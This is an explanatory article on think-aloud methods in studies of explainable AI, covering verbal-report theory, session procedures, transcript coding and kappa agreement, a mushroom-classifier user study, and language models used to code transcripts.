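# Think-aloud studies of explainable AI: what people say while they read model explanations

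## What the think-aloud method is and why it is used on AI explanations

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do a task, and researchers record and analyse what they say. Psychologists developed the method to study problem solving. Software designers took it up in the early 1980s to find out where users get stuck, and researchers now apply it to explainable AI, which covers systems that present some account of how they reached a prediction. These researchers want to learn which parts of that account people read, what people take those parts to mean, and why they then follow or overrule the system.

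In this invented example, a loan officer looks at an application on a screen. An AI system predicts that the applicant will repay, and a chart below the prediction lists his income, debts, years in the job and a few other features, each with a bar. Green bars count towards repayment and red bars against it. The officer has agreed to think aloud, and before approving the loan she says: "Repay, okay, eighty-one per cent. Income's the long green one, so he earns a lot. Debt, red, short. Not much debt, good. Two years in the job, hm, I'd want more than that. But it's green. Fine, yes, I'd give it to him."

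Her decision alone shows only that she agreed with the AI, while the recording also shows that she misread the chart. She took a long bar to mean a high income and a short one to mean a small debt, but the length of a bar shows how much that feature counted in the prediction. The applicant could have a large debt and still have a short red bar if the system gives debt little weight. She also had a doubt about the two years, which she dropped when she saw the colour of the bar.

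### What people are able to report

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists would have been wary of such a recording. The behaviourists had discredited introspection, the trained observation of one's own mind, and their suspicion extended to almost anything subjects said about their thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought this inconsistent, since the same experimenters readily accepted a subject's spoken "yes" or "no" at the end of a trial. They proposed to treat spoken thoughts as data of the same standing as reaction times or eye movements. That requires a theory of how people produce the words, just as a physicist who weighs something needs at least a basic theory of how the balance works.

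Ericsson and Simon's theory starts from a common model of memory. The senses hold new information for a moment, and long-term memory stores a great deal but is slow to retrieve from. Between them is short-term memory, which contains the few items a person is attending to now. Ericsson and Simon tentatively suggest four. People can put into words only what is in short-term memory, so anything in long-term memory has to be brought back there first. When people talk while they work, their talk therefore follows the order in which they attend to things, but leaves out the processes that move their attention from one thing to the next.

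Mental arithmetic shows the difference. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 may think of the 7, the 3 to carry, the intermediate product 315 and the final 765 in turn, and can say each of them aloud. Adding 3 and 4 gives them no intermediate steps to report, because the answer comes out of long-term memory in one step.

The theory also predicts when a recording will capture little of a person's thinking. People recognise a familiar face or word in perhaps a tenth of a second, and the features they recognise it by never enter short-term memory. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, people stop attending to its intermediate steps, so a novice may be able to report steps that an expert no longer can. This is probably a less serious problem for studies of specialists than it sounds, because Ericsson and Simon (1998) report in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that experts who think aloud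 still voice a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning. People also tend to fall silent under a heavy mental load, so a recording may break off just where the task gets hard.

Silence is poor evidence of what a participant was thinking. If a loan officer never mentions an applicant's age, she may have ignored it, or she may have taken it in at a glance. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol (the written record of a session) is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

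### Three levels of verbalization

According to this theory, whether talking disturbs thinking depends on how much work it takes to put the thought into words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization.

At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words, as when someone doing arithmetic mutters "carry the three." The theory predicts that saying these thoughts aloud does not change the person's thinking or its speed.

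At Level 2, the thought is not yet in words. It may be an image, for example, and the speaker has to describe it. This takes time and may slow the task down, and some thoughts will go unspoken when the task is pressing, but the order and content of the thoughts should stay largely the same. Much of what people think while reading a bar chart is presumably of this kind, as when they call a bar they see "the long green one".

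Level 3 covers everything that needs further processing before people can say it. This includes filtering. For example, drivers asked to name every traffic hazard they notice must keep checking whether what they see counts as a hazard. More importantly, Level 3 includes giving reasons, motives and explanations, which people often do not have ready while they act.

Only Level 3 should change the course of thinking, because short-term memory is small. At the first two levels, people describe items that the task has already put in short-term memory. At Level 3, a person asked for a reason may have to retrieve or construct one, which takes up room in memory and becomes the starting point for the next thought. If the reason would have come up anyway, the theory predicts little effect. Ericsson and Simon add in their later article that explaining something to a listener is a separate task. The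 speaker must spell out compressed thoughts, find expressions the listener can follow and correct slips, and so tends to adopt orderly strategies that are easy to describe. This often changes performance, usually for the better.

In a study of AI explanations, thinking aloud can cause as much trouble by improving participants' performance as by harming it. A loan officer who has to justify every approval will probably read the chart more carefully than usual, and the researcher may then credit the chart with the improvement. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, cite a large review that supports the theory, but note that other researchers dispute that Level 2 verbalization is harmless.

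### How a session runs

The rules of a classic session follow from the three levels. The researcher asks the participant to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, and does not ask for explanations. This is hard because people, especially students, expect to explain themselves to a listener. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend a few warm-up tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. The researcher wants to hear fragments like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "let's see" rather than an explanation. Hertzum and Holmegaard had their participants multiply 11 by 12, count the windows in a friend's home, name twenty animals, and take a pen apart and put it back together. Counting windows gives participants practice in putting images into words, because most people count them in a mental picture.

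Once the real task begins, the researcher says as little as possible, only reminding participants to keep talking when they go quiet. Lewis and Rieman (1993), in *Task-Centered User Interface Design*, a handbook for software designers, list "Tell me what you are thinking" as a good prompt and "Why did you do that?" as a bad one. They advise researchers to make clear that they are testing the system, not the user. Participants should voice any questions they have, but the researcher will not answer them, which people find odd at first and then get used to. The researcher should also decide in advance when to help and record every instance, because one hint can change everything that follows.

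Researchers can record a session with handwritten notes, or with a video of the screen and a microphone on the participant's lapel. Adding a log of clicks synchronised with the audio is better still. Synchronisation is important for charts and highlighted text because researchers can't interpret a remark like "that one's odd" unless they know which bar the participant was looking at. Afterwards, they usually transcribe the speech, divide it into segments and give each segment a label, or code.

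### Speaking during the task and speaking afterwards

The procedure just described yields a concurrent report. A retrospective report comes after the task, sometimes while the person watches a recording of the session. Its attraction is that it leaves the task alone: the officer reads the chart in silence, as she would at work, and talks later. (If she knows the questions are coming, she may still prepare for them.)

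People who report their thoughts after a task forget some of them. Directly after a short task, some of what they attended to is still in short-term memory. Later, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing one new item there takes eight to ten seconds, longer than many passing thoughts last. Similar cases are also hard to tell apart in memory, so an officer who has seen twenty applications with the same six features will struggle to say what she thought about the ninth. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes the problem worse, because people can answer it from their ideas about how one should do such tasks, without recalling what they did.

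Lewis and Rieman describe a user who struggled with a text processor for hours but could not recall any particular problems when Lewis asked about them afterward. They suspect that people who get past a difficulty remember the solution and forget the problem. If the same happens with AI explanations, an interview at the end of a session will miss the misreadings that people corrected along the way.

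Some psychologists have gone further and doubted that people know their own reasons at all. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose among identical pairs of stockings. Most picked the pair on the right, yet they explained the choice by its sheerness or workmanship. Ericsson and Simon reply that the studies in the review mostly asked the wrong questions. Experimenters asked after a delay, or asked people how they would have acted in other circumstances, or why they had behaved differently from a group they had never seen. People could not have answered such questions from memory. Ericsson and Simon also reexamine a classic experiment by Norman Maier, in which people tried to tie together two hanging strings. They solved the problem more often after Maier brushed against one string and set it swinging, and many did not mention this hint afterwards.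 But those who failed to mention it had reached the solution in a single step, and everyone who described more than one step did report it. The reply is convincing as a defence of concurrent reports. However, Ericsson and Simon concede that answers to "why" are a different and weaker kind of evidence, and this concession shaped the method's later history.

### How usability testing loosened the rules

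Clayton Lewis brought the method into software design with a 1982 report at IBM. *Learning to use a text processing system* (Lewis and Mack, 1982) drew on think-aloud protocols from people learning such a program. The method suited designers because it exposes faults that are hard for them to see. Lewis and Rieman describe a test of a law-office system whose screens and manual used the word "parameter" throughout. Test users read it as "perimeter", which an observer would have struggled to guess from watching their mistakes without hearing them think aloud.

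Designers wanted more than fragments of inner speech, so they began to ask questions. Boren and Ramey (2000), in *Thinking aloud*, found that usability testers did not follow the theory they usually cited. Testers asked participants to clarify what they had said and prompted them to reflect. According to O'Brien and Wilson (2023), in *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, Boren and Ramey believed that testers did this on purpose because the testers found Level 3 talk more useful than the other two kinds.

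Practitioners who use the think-aloud method often ask participants for more than their spontaneous thoughts. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* reports a 2018 survey of 197 professionals, 169 of whom used the method. Of those 169, 61% almost never held a practice session and 78% prompted participants with questions. Just 7% asked only for what came naturally to mind. 80% also asked people to voice their feelings, and a third asked for suggestions about the design. Moderating styles also vary considerably. A 2010 experiment, described in *think aloud protocol can influence results of usability testing* (2013), compared a moderator who could say only "Keep talking" with one who could also murmur "Mm-hmm" and with a coach who asked questions like "Can you explain why you clicked on that link?"

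The nine testers whom O'Brien and Wilson interviewed knew that their questions changed what participants did. They asked them anyway, to get more useful material or to slow down a user who was racing ahead, and they thought a session could be informative without being wholly realistic. This seems reasonable when the aim is to find confusing words, since a word like "perimeter" is a fault in the system even if a tester's question brought it to light. O'Brien and Wilson also explain the harm more precisely than the textbook warning does. The answer to a "why" question may be good, but the extra thinking it requires affects everything the participant does next.

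Studies of AI explanations have mostly adopted the looser practice. In the script for *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants are asked to talk through their decisions as they make them and warned that the moderator may ask why they did something. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to draw on the same study, lists prompts for participants who do not voice their thoughts. The first is an open question about their first impression of the screen, and the last is "Did the AI's certainty score impact your decision in any way?"

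Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone used a certain intermediate goal in solving a problem. The person may mention it unasked, name it when asked whether there were any such goals, or say "yes" when asked about that specific goal. The spontaneous mention is the best evidence and the "yes" is the worst, since a person can say "yes" without consulting any memory. A specific question also acts as a hint, so a participant who has just heard the moderator ask about the certainty score will very likely look at it on the next claim. When a transcript shows people attending to part of an explanation, a reader should therefore check whether they or the moderator brought it up first.

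### Explanations, forward simulation and reliance

These studies mainly use two kinds of explanation. A feature-based explanation shows how much each input feature counted for or against a prediction, like the loan officer's bars. Two widely used techniques for producing these are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the case, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the features according to how much each adds, on average, in combination with the others. Readers can mistake a feature's weight in the prediction for its amount. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, often with their true outcomes, such as three earlier applicants with about the same income and debt, two of whom repaid. Readers can mistake a pattern in these few cases for a general rule.

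Researchers often test whether someone has understood an explanation by using forward simulation, in which the person predicts what the AI will output for a given case. The loan officer might see a new applicant with a low income and no debts, with the AI's answer hidden, and have to say whether the system will predict repayment. The right answer is whatever the system outputs, even if the system is wrong about the applicant. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an interview study of how people misread explanations, used a demanding version in which participants saw explanations for one applicant, Alex, and had to predict the AI's score for a second applicant from those alone. In *CoAX* (2026), people thought aloud during forward simulation so that the researchers had both their predictions and a record of how they reached them.

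Other studies look at what people decide with the AI's help. Reliance is following the AI's answer, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. Explanations do not reliably prevent overreliance and can encourage it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, reports user studies in which example-based and rule-based explanations were persuasive and often led people to follow the AI even when its predictions were wrong.

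### What a final decision leaves out

A result like that shows researchers that something went wrong in the reading, but not what. Lewis and Rieman distinguish bottom-line data, such as times, errors and success rates, from process data, which cover what people did and thought along the way. They argue for collecting process data first because a designer who knows only that every user took twice as long as planned has no idea what to change.

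Suppose an experiment finds that loan officers with a feature chart accept wrong predictions just as often as officers without one. Some may never have looked at the chart. Others may have mistaken weight for amount, as the officer in the example did. Others may have read the chart correctly and found it plausible, because the chart for a wrong prediction can look as sensible as the chart for a right one. A few may have noticed something odd but ignored it because the system reported 81% confidence. All of them accepted the prediction, but the first group needs the chart in a different place, the second needs clearer labels, the third needs another sort of explanation, and the fourth might do better if the percentage were hidden until they had decided.

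When people voice the relevant thoughts, a think-aloud record can show whether they formed a view before or after looking at the AI's answer, when a doubt arose and what settled it, and what a word or colour meant to them. In forward simulation, it can also reveal that a correct guess rests on a bad rule. For example, someone might count the green bars and ignore their length, which will fail when one long red bar outweighs several short green ones.

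Researchers still need to measure outcomes to answer some questions. A dozen transcripts cannot establish how common a misreading is among loan officers, and people will not mention an influence they never notice, such as the position of stockings on a table when they choose a pair. Times and error counts should also come from a separate test. Lewis and Rieman warn against taking them from a think-aloud session, because talking slows some people down and leads others to think more carefully and so work faster.

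## How transcripts are coded: a study of mushroom classification

A researcher can simply describe a single loan officer's transcript. When she has forty long transcripts, coding lets her compare what different people said about the same chart. Every count in a think-aloud study depends on the codes and on the judgement of whoever attached them. The process is unusually easy to see in a Polish study of mushroom classification, because the researchers published their transcripts, list of codes and counts.

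### Thirty-nine people and fourteen slides

Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, asked 39 people to make sense of explanations of one classifier. The classifier combined many small decision trees to sort mushrooms into two groups, edible and inedible/poisonous. It had learned from records of 61,069 mushrooms of 173 species, some real and some generated from field guide descriptions, and was right 99.97% of the time.

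Thirteen of the participants were mushroom experts, among them professional mycologists and serious amateurs. Eight were students with a background in computing and data. The other 18 studied social sciences or humanities, such as psychology and journalism. All of them saw 14 slides. Some slides summarised the data in tables and histograms, and others explained the model:

- A SHAP "waterfall" chart started from the model's average prediction and showed how each feature of one mushroom moved it up or down. A second SHAP chart, the "bee swarm", did this for many mushrooms at once.
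- A LIME chart showed which features on average pushed predictions towards edible or poisonous.
- Anchor slides listed conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. On one slide, a mushroom that met them all would come out as edible with 97.2% certainty.
- A counterfactual slide listed the smallest changes to a poisonous mushroom's record that would make the model call it edible.

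Participants first answered 17 questions about the slides. The students then used what they had learned to classify three mushrooms, and rearranged the slides into the order they found most useful. The experts did neither of the last two tasks (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*).

Both papers list 66 coded items: 13 expert transcripts, 27 student transcripts, and 26 sets of notes that the session leaders wrote afterwards. But there were only 26 students, and the dataset paper elsewhere gives a total of 39 transcripts, one for each participant. Neither paper explains the extra transcript. It may come from a session saved in two parts, and one transcript in forty would hardly change the results. The notes are a bigger concern. There are as many sets of notes as students, so the notes presumably all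 come from student sessions. If so, the coded material on students includes both their own words and the session leaders', while the material on experts contains only speech.

### From transcript to themes

Bobek and colleagues used thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns in what people say or write. Researchers first read the transcripts until they know them well, then divide them into segments. A segment can be a sentence, the words between two pauses or everything a person says about one slide. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), a study of students using tutoring software, merged everything a student said between two actions on the screen, because a single utterance was often too short to show the student's strategy.

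The researcher then does open coding, giving each segment a short label that stays close to the participant's words. The passage and codes below are an invented example in which a psychology student is looking at the waterfall chart for one mushroom.

| Segment | What the student says | First code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, red pushes it to poisonous, blue to edible." | Reads colours correctly |
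| 2 | "Stalk height's the longest, so it's got a really tall stalk." | Takes weight for amount |
| 3 | "E, f, of X… no idea what that is." | Notation not understood |
| 4 | "My gran goes by the smell." | Family knowledge of mushrooms |
| 5 | "Smell isn't even on here. That's a bit worrying." | Misses a feature she expects |
| 6 | "But they said it's right ninety-nine per cent of the time, so, poisonous." | Reported accuracy settles doubt |

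After a few transcripts, the researcher has too many codes, and several mean nearly the same thing. She merges them and writes a codebook that defines each code and its limits. One code in *PatchLens* (2026), a study of AI explanations for non-experts, covers "an explicit claim of perceived understanding; not measured learning". A coder using this definition records "ah, now I get it" as a claim, not as proof that the person understood. Codebooks often have a tree structure. Bobek and colleagues, for example, put "layout" under "aesthetics" and had other branches for feelings, criteria such as credibility, and kinds of prior knowledge. Two researchers first independently drew up codes from the transcripts, and the team then related the codes to what they wanted to evaluate. Once a codebook is stable, the coders apply it to all the transcripts.

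Finally, the researcher looks for themes. "Knowledge of mushrooms" would be a weak theme because it only names a topic. "Doubts from experience give way to the model's reported accuracy" is better because it connects segments 4 to 6 and makes a claim that other transcripts could contradict, if they include people who kept their doubts.

Grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in the 1960s, uses similar techniques to build a theory of the behaviour. In a common version, researchers start with open coding, then use axial coding to work out how the codes relate (for example, when a doubt arises and what the person does next) and selective coding to organise everything around one central category. Researchers also choose new participants to test the theory as it develops. Some studies use only the coding steps. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade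 and colleagues, 2026) used a codebook developed through open, axial and selective coding to label 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI system.

### What the codes showed about the three groups

Students with data skills spoke more than the others about whether the charts were comprehensible, appropriate or unreadable. Coders also noted trust, difficulty, confusion and feeling overwhelmed more often in this group. Students from the social sciences and humanities talked more about colours and other visual details and asked for more supplementary material. Coders noted uncertainty, tiredness, reluctance and nervousness more often among them.

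The experts mostly judged the slides by what they knew about mushrooms. All 13 said that whether a mushroom is toxic depends on its species. Ten of them guessed at how the AI had assigned mushrooms to species, or how it could do this better with fuller data. They mainly felt overwhelmed, much more so than the students did. Yet in a questionnaire they rated the explanations as rather understandable and only moderately difficult. A designer who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the charts worked reasonably well for experts.

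Bobek and colleagues coded passages as "omission" when an expert stopped interpreting the chart and explained the biology or classification of mushrooms instead. They identified two reasons for this. Some experts could not read the chart and made up for it by showing what they did know. Others refused to interpret it, arguing that its data were worthless for identifying a species.

An expert might say, "Well, with an Amanita you'd want to dig up the base of the stalk," either because she can't read the chart or because she thinks the data are useless. A clearer chart might help in the first case but not in the second, where the model needs other data. The coder can't tell which reason applies unless the expert says more, and a count of omissions combines the two.

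Bobek and colleagues write that only experts behaved in this way, but their coding procedure makes this hard to check. The team added several codes for the expert transcripts, apparently including "omission", and according to the dataset paper the student results therefore do not cover every code. The team may have added "omission" because they had seen nothing like it among the students. But if nobody rechecked the student transcripts for it, its absence from the student results is weak evidence that only experts did it. The invented student's remark about her gran is a small digression of the same kind.

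### When two coders disagree

Another coder might label segment 2 of the invented passage "Identifies the most important feature". This would also be correct, since the longest bar marks the feature with the most weight. Researchers who take a codebook approach treat such a disagreement as a sign that the definitions or the training need work. Two coders label the same sample separately, compare the results and revise the codebook until they agree well enough, and then divide up the rest. The coders in the tutoring study divided up the work after 162 utterances. Some teams also hide from coders whether a participant's decision was correct, so that the outcome can't influence the labels.

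Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed the best-known version of thematic analysis, do not use this test. In their reflexive approach, a code is an interpretation, and the researcher's background helps her make it. Two people may read segment 2 differently, both with good reason. If they agree after training, that shows they have learned to read alike, not that they read correctly. A single researcher can therefore code all the material, and readers judge the analysis by how well she argues it and how open she is about her standpoint.

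Bobek and colleagues describe their analysis as reflexive and cite Braun and Clarke. In practice, three coders worked together on a shared tree of codes, and the team then compared how often the codes occurred in each group. They report no measure of agreement between coders. This is consistent with the reflexive approach for an interpretive finding, such as the two reasons behind omission, but the comparison of frequencies needs such a measure. If one coder applied "trust" more freely than the others and coded most of the data students' transcripts, these students would look more concerned with trust than they were.

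The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders decide whether the code "takes weight for amount" applies to each of 100 segments.

| | Second coder applies it | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder applies it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 segments, so observed agreement is 0.85. Much of this could be luck, because both coders leave most segments unlabelled. If they had labelled at random, the first at a rate of 30% and the second at 25%, both would have applied the code to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the segments and both would have withheld it from 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.60. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

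κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

On a widely used scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. That label overstates the agreement here, since the coders agreed on only 20 of the 35 segments in which at least one of them saw the misreading.

Kappa also drops sharply when a code is rare. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026), a study of what 43 learners thought of AI feedback on their writing, two coders agreed on one rare code for 90.7% of the learners but reached a kappa of only 0.449. These figures would result if both coders applied the code to the same two learners and each also applied it to two learners the other did not. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which coded conversations with an AI agent, had the same problem with its two rarest codes and added a prevalence-adjusted kappa.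 This measure is twice the observed agreement minus one, which would raise the 0.449 to 0.81. But it can overstate the coders' reliability, since most of that agreement concerns people to whom the code plainly does not apply. Rare codes are often the interesting ones in studies of explanations, because a dangerous misreading may come up only three or four times. With so few cases, researchers would do better to print the disputed passages so that readers can judge them.

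Agreement scores and percentages in the same paper can come from different sets of labels. In *PatchLens*, two coders applied 23 codes to 183 written answers. The kappas compare the labels they chose independently, but the percentages come from the labels they settled on afterwards. They had to resolve 107 of the answers by discussion.

### Whether frequent codes show what matters to users

Bobek and colleagues treat how often a code appears, and how often it appears alongside other codes, as a sign of how much a topic preoccupies a user. They caution that participants first have to put their thoughts into words and that researchers then interpret those words.

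The researchers' own questions partly explain how often some codes appear. Each of the 17 questions concerned a particular slide, and the team also asked everyone for improvements, so high counts for comprehensibility and recommendations are expected. One difference between the groups is more convincing because the questions don't explain it. The experts made more recommendations than the students, even though only the students did the rearranging task, which the team had designed to elicit recommendations.

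Counting also gives a passing remark the same weight as a decisive one. The invented student may mention colours ten times while finding her way around the slides and the missing smell only once, even though the missing smell is her only reason to doubt the model. An expert who dismisses a chart as useless needs to say so only once. People also leave out what they recognise at a glance, as Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts, so a feature that everyone uses without effort may never be coded.

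Some codes don't record whether a remark was positive or negative. A student who says a chart is easy to follow and another who says it is impossible to follow might both be coded "comprehensibility". *PatchLens* avoids this by using separate codes for good and bad usability. It also runs no significance tests on code frequencies, which seems wise. In a group of eight, like one of those in the mushroom study, one talkative participant can shift a total considerably.

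The number of people who raise a point unprompted is more informative than the number of times it comes up. Ten of the 13 experts speculated about how the AI could have assigned mushrooms to species, apparently without being asked, which is good evidence that experts wonder about this. Bobek and colleagues also report that codes had begun to repeat in all three groups, which suggests that they had found most of the common reactions but does not rank them.

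### Whether answering a question is thinking aloud

*Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of programmers, used the classic open instruction. The experimenters told participants, "You cannot say too much", and asked them to say when they were confused, looking for something or forming a hypothesis. *Micro-entries* (2020) cites Boren and Ramey's view that researchers should justify any departure from the classic rules.

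Bobek and colleagues followed some of these rules. They played participants a recording of someone thinking aloud about an unrelated website, to avoid suggesting how to read the charts, and they broke long silences with neutral reminders such as "what are you currently looking at?" But they also kept a sheet of paper with the current question in front of the student. The main question was what a given visualisation "tells you" about distinguishing edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones. The dataset paper describes the sessions as both interviews and think-aloud sessions.

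The transcript contains both thinking aloud and answers to interview questions, and the codes do not separate them. A question can serve as a task, just as multiplying 24 by 36 can, so a person who mutters while working out the answer is thinking aloud in the full sense. When she then tells the researcher, "So, tall ones are poisonous", she is answering an interview question.

Misreadings, such as reading "parameter" as "perimeter", still count as evidence even if they came up in answer to a question. The sessions are weaker evidence of what people would look at if left alone, or whether they would look at the charts at all. The students talked while making a decision only when they classified the three mushrooms.

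The wording of the question may also have caused some of the omissions. The question was about telling mushrooms apart, so "you have to know the species" is a sensible answer, and it counts as an omission only if the question was really about the model. If the researchers had asked, "What does this chart show about how the AI decides?", some experts might have gone on interpreting the chart. Teachers ran the sessions with students, which Bobek and colleagues warn may have influenced what the students said about trusting the AI, including those who said they would set aside their own knowledge of mushrooms in its favour.

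### What language models now do in coding

Think-aloud studies are small largely because people code transcripts slowly. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people talk while they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After discarding recordings with nothing relevant, they had 4,947 attempts from 541 people. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. If a player has 4, 6, 1 and 1 and says "four times six", the graph gets a line from those four numbers to 24, 1 and 1. Another program checked the arithmetic and returned faulty graphs to the model for correction, up to five times.

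To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen attempts by hand. The team then measured how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models agreed less with the humans than the humans did with each other, although the ranges overlapped considerably for the best three. Coding everything would have taken 816 hours at the humans' pace, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took under two hours and cost $74.

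With so many attempts, Wurgaft and colleagues could see why people failed. Among people who failed a problem that required division, 47% had never tried to divide. Another result depended on which model did the coding. In Claude's graphs, people solved 65% of problems when they set one subgoal and worked backwards from it, and 53% when they set none. This pattern was weaker or not significant with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Those two models made more errors, so Claude's result is probably closer to the truth, but a team that used only one model would have missed the discrepancy. Today's models are much stronger, and the gap to human coders may have narrowed.

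Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, used 44,038 transcripts, each paired with the speaker's choice in a risky decision, to check language models against behaviour rather than against human coders. Given what people said while deciding, the language models predicted choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. In a related study, *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), the reasons a model identified in people's free-text reports matched their choices between lotteries in 95% of trials. These checks show that what people say is related to what they choose. They are less useful for checking individual codes, because a remark like "I'll take the sure fifty" reveals the choice whether or not the reason has been coded correctly.

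A more demanding test is whether the transcripts add anything to the choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs that imitate how each of 72 people chose between gambles. For 59.7% of the people, programs written with the transcripts as well as the choices were a better fit to choices the model had not been given. For 69.4%, adding the transcripts changed the family of the best program, for example to one that sums up each gamble before comparing them, and so changed the account of how the person had decided.

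These tasks have few possible answers. Coding with Liu and colleagues' 72-item codebook for teachers' messages is closer to what explanation studies need. Three trained people and five language models applied it, and the team measured agreement between two coders as the number of codes both had assigned divided by the number that at least one had assigned. Agreement was 0.52 between two people and only 0.30 between a person and a model. An independent education researcher, who compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them, preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These preferences don't support the conclusion researchers would ordinarily draw from the lower agreement, that the models coded badly. For several codes, the expert rejected a reading the human coders shared and favoured the models' instead.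 One expert's preferences are a weak standard, but the result supports Braun and Clarke's suspicion that agreement may reflect no more than a shared habit.

Models are particularly weak at counting how often each category occurs. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), three models and a person coded 11 sessions with database users. The models largely agreed with the person on which sessions contained the most frustration (a correlation of 0.82), but they over-counted most categories and under-counted hesitation. Under-counting hesitation in a study of explanations would hide the moments when a user begins to doubt a chart.

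Some researchers also let models propose themes. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) took Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Braun and Clarke's six phases one at a time. In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) instead built a tool in which the researcher reviews and corrects the codes and themes at each stage. The 18 researchers who tried it on Reddit posts reported less work. This tool fits the reflexive approach better because a person still does the interpreting.

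Nobody appears to have tested automated coding on recordings of people reading AI explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports using ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to help program statistical analyses and format tables, but doesn't mention using them to code transcripts. Results from the Game of 24 may not carry over, because a program can check whether four times six makes 24 but not whether "that one's odd" expresses doubt about the model or trouble with the chart.

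The public mushroom dataset, *XAI-FUNGI*, would be an obvious place to start testing whether a model can code transcripts, since its transcripts are tagged with the slide and question under discussion. They are in Polish, which is probably a minor obstacle for current models. A more serious problem is that the summary file gives code counts per participant and type of explanation, so a model could match the totals while labelling the wrong passages. There is also no figure for how well the three human coders agreed, so nobody could say how much agreement to expect from a model. Two people would first have to recode a sample by hand, independently and segment by segment.

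## Does speaking aloud change the thinking it reports?

A think-aloud record can mislead in two ways. Having to speak may change how a person thinks, how fast she works or how well she does, which psychologists call reactivity. Her words may also fail to match her thinking, in which case the report lacks veridicality. Suppose the loan officer reads the chart more carefully because a researcher is listening, and describes that reading accurately. Her report is veridical, but it doesn't describe how she normally reads the chart. If she reads it as usual but never mentions the percentage that determined her decision, her report is incomplete even though there is no reactivity.

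Researchers test for reactivity by comparing people who speak with a silent group on accuracy and time. Veridicality is harder to test because the test requires a second record of the same thinking, and such records hardly exist. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, add that checking a report's accuracy is of little use if speaking has altered the thinking. They consider invented thoughts a more serious problem than missing ones because analysts treat the inventions as real.

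### Misreported causes

The best-known attack on verbal reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they usually name a cause that seems plausible rather than recall what moved them. Such explanations are correct only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

The 52 stocking shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position. When interviewers suggested that position had influenced their choice, nearly all of them denied it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students answered that their mothers used it or that they liked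 the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recite them.

People also named causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some read a version without its description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted much the same effect. This is the best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since people who had read the description knew no more about its effect than people who were guessing.

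The experiment most relevant to AI advice concerned anchoring, the influence of a known value on a person's estimate. Students estimated how people would behave on average in three studies, after learning how one participant had behaved. This strongly influenced some estimates and had no effect on others, yet the students reported relying on it moderately every time. An AI's prediction can also act as an anchor. If people are equally bad at noticing its effect, their answers to "How much did the AI influence you?" will be a very poor measure of its influence.

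Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. Shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. The word pairs may have been only one of several causes, so the student who credited her mother's detergent may have been partly right.

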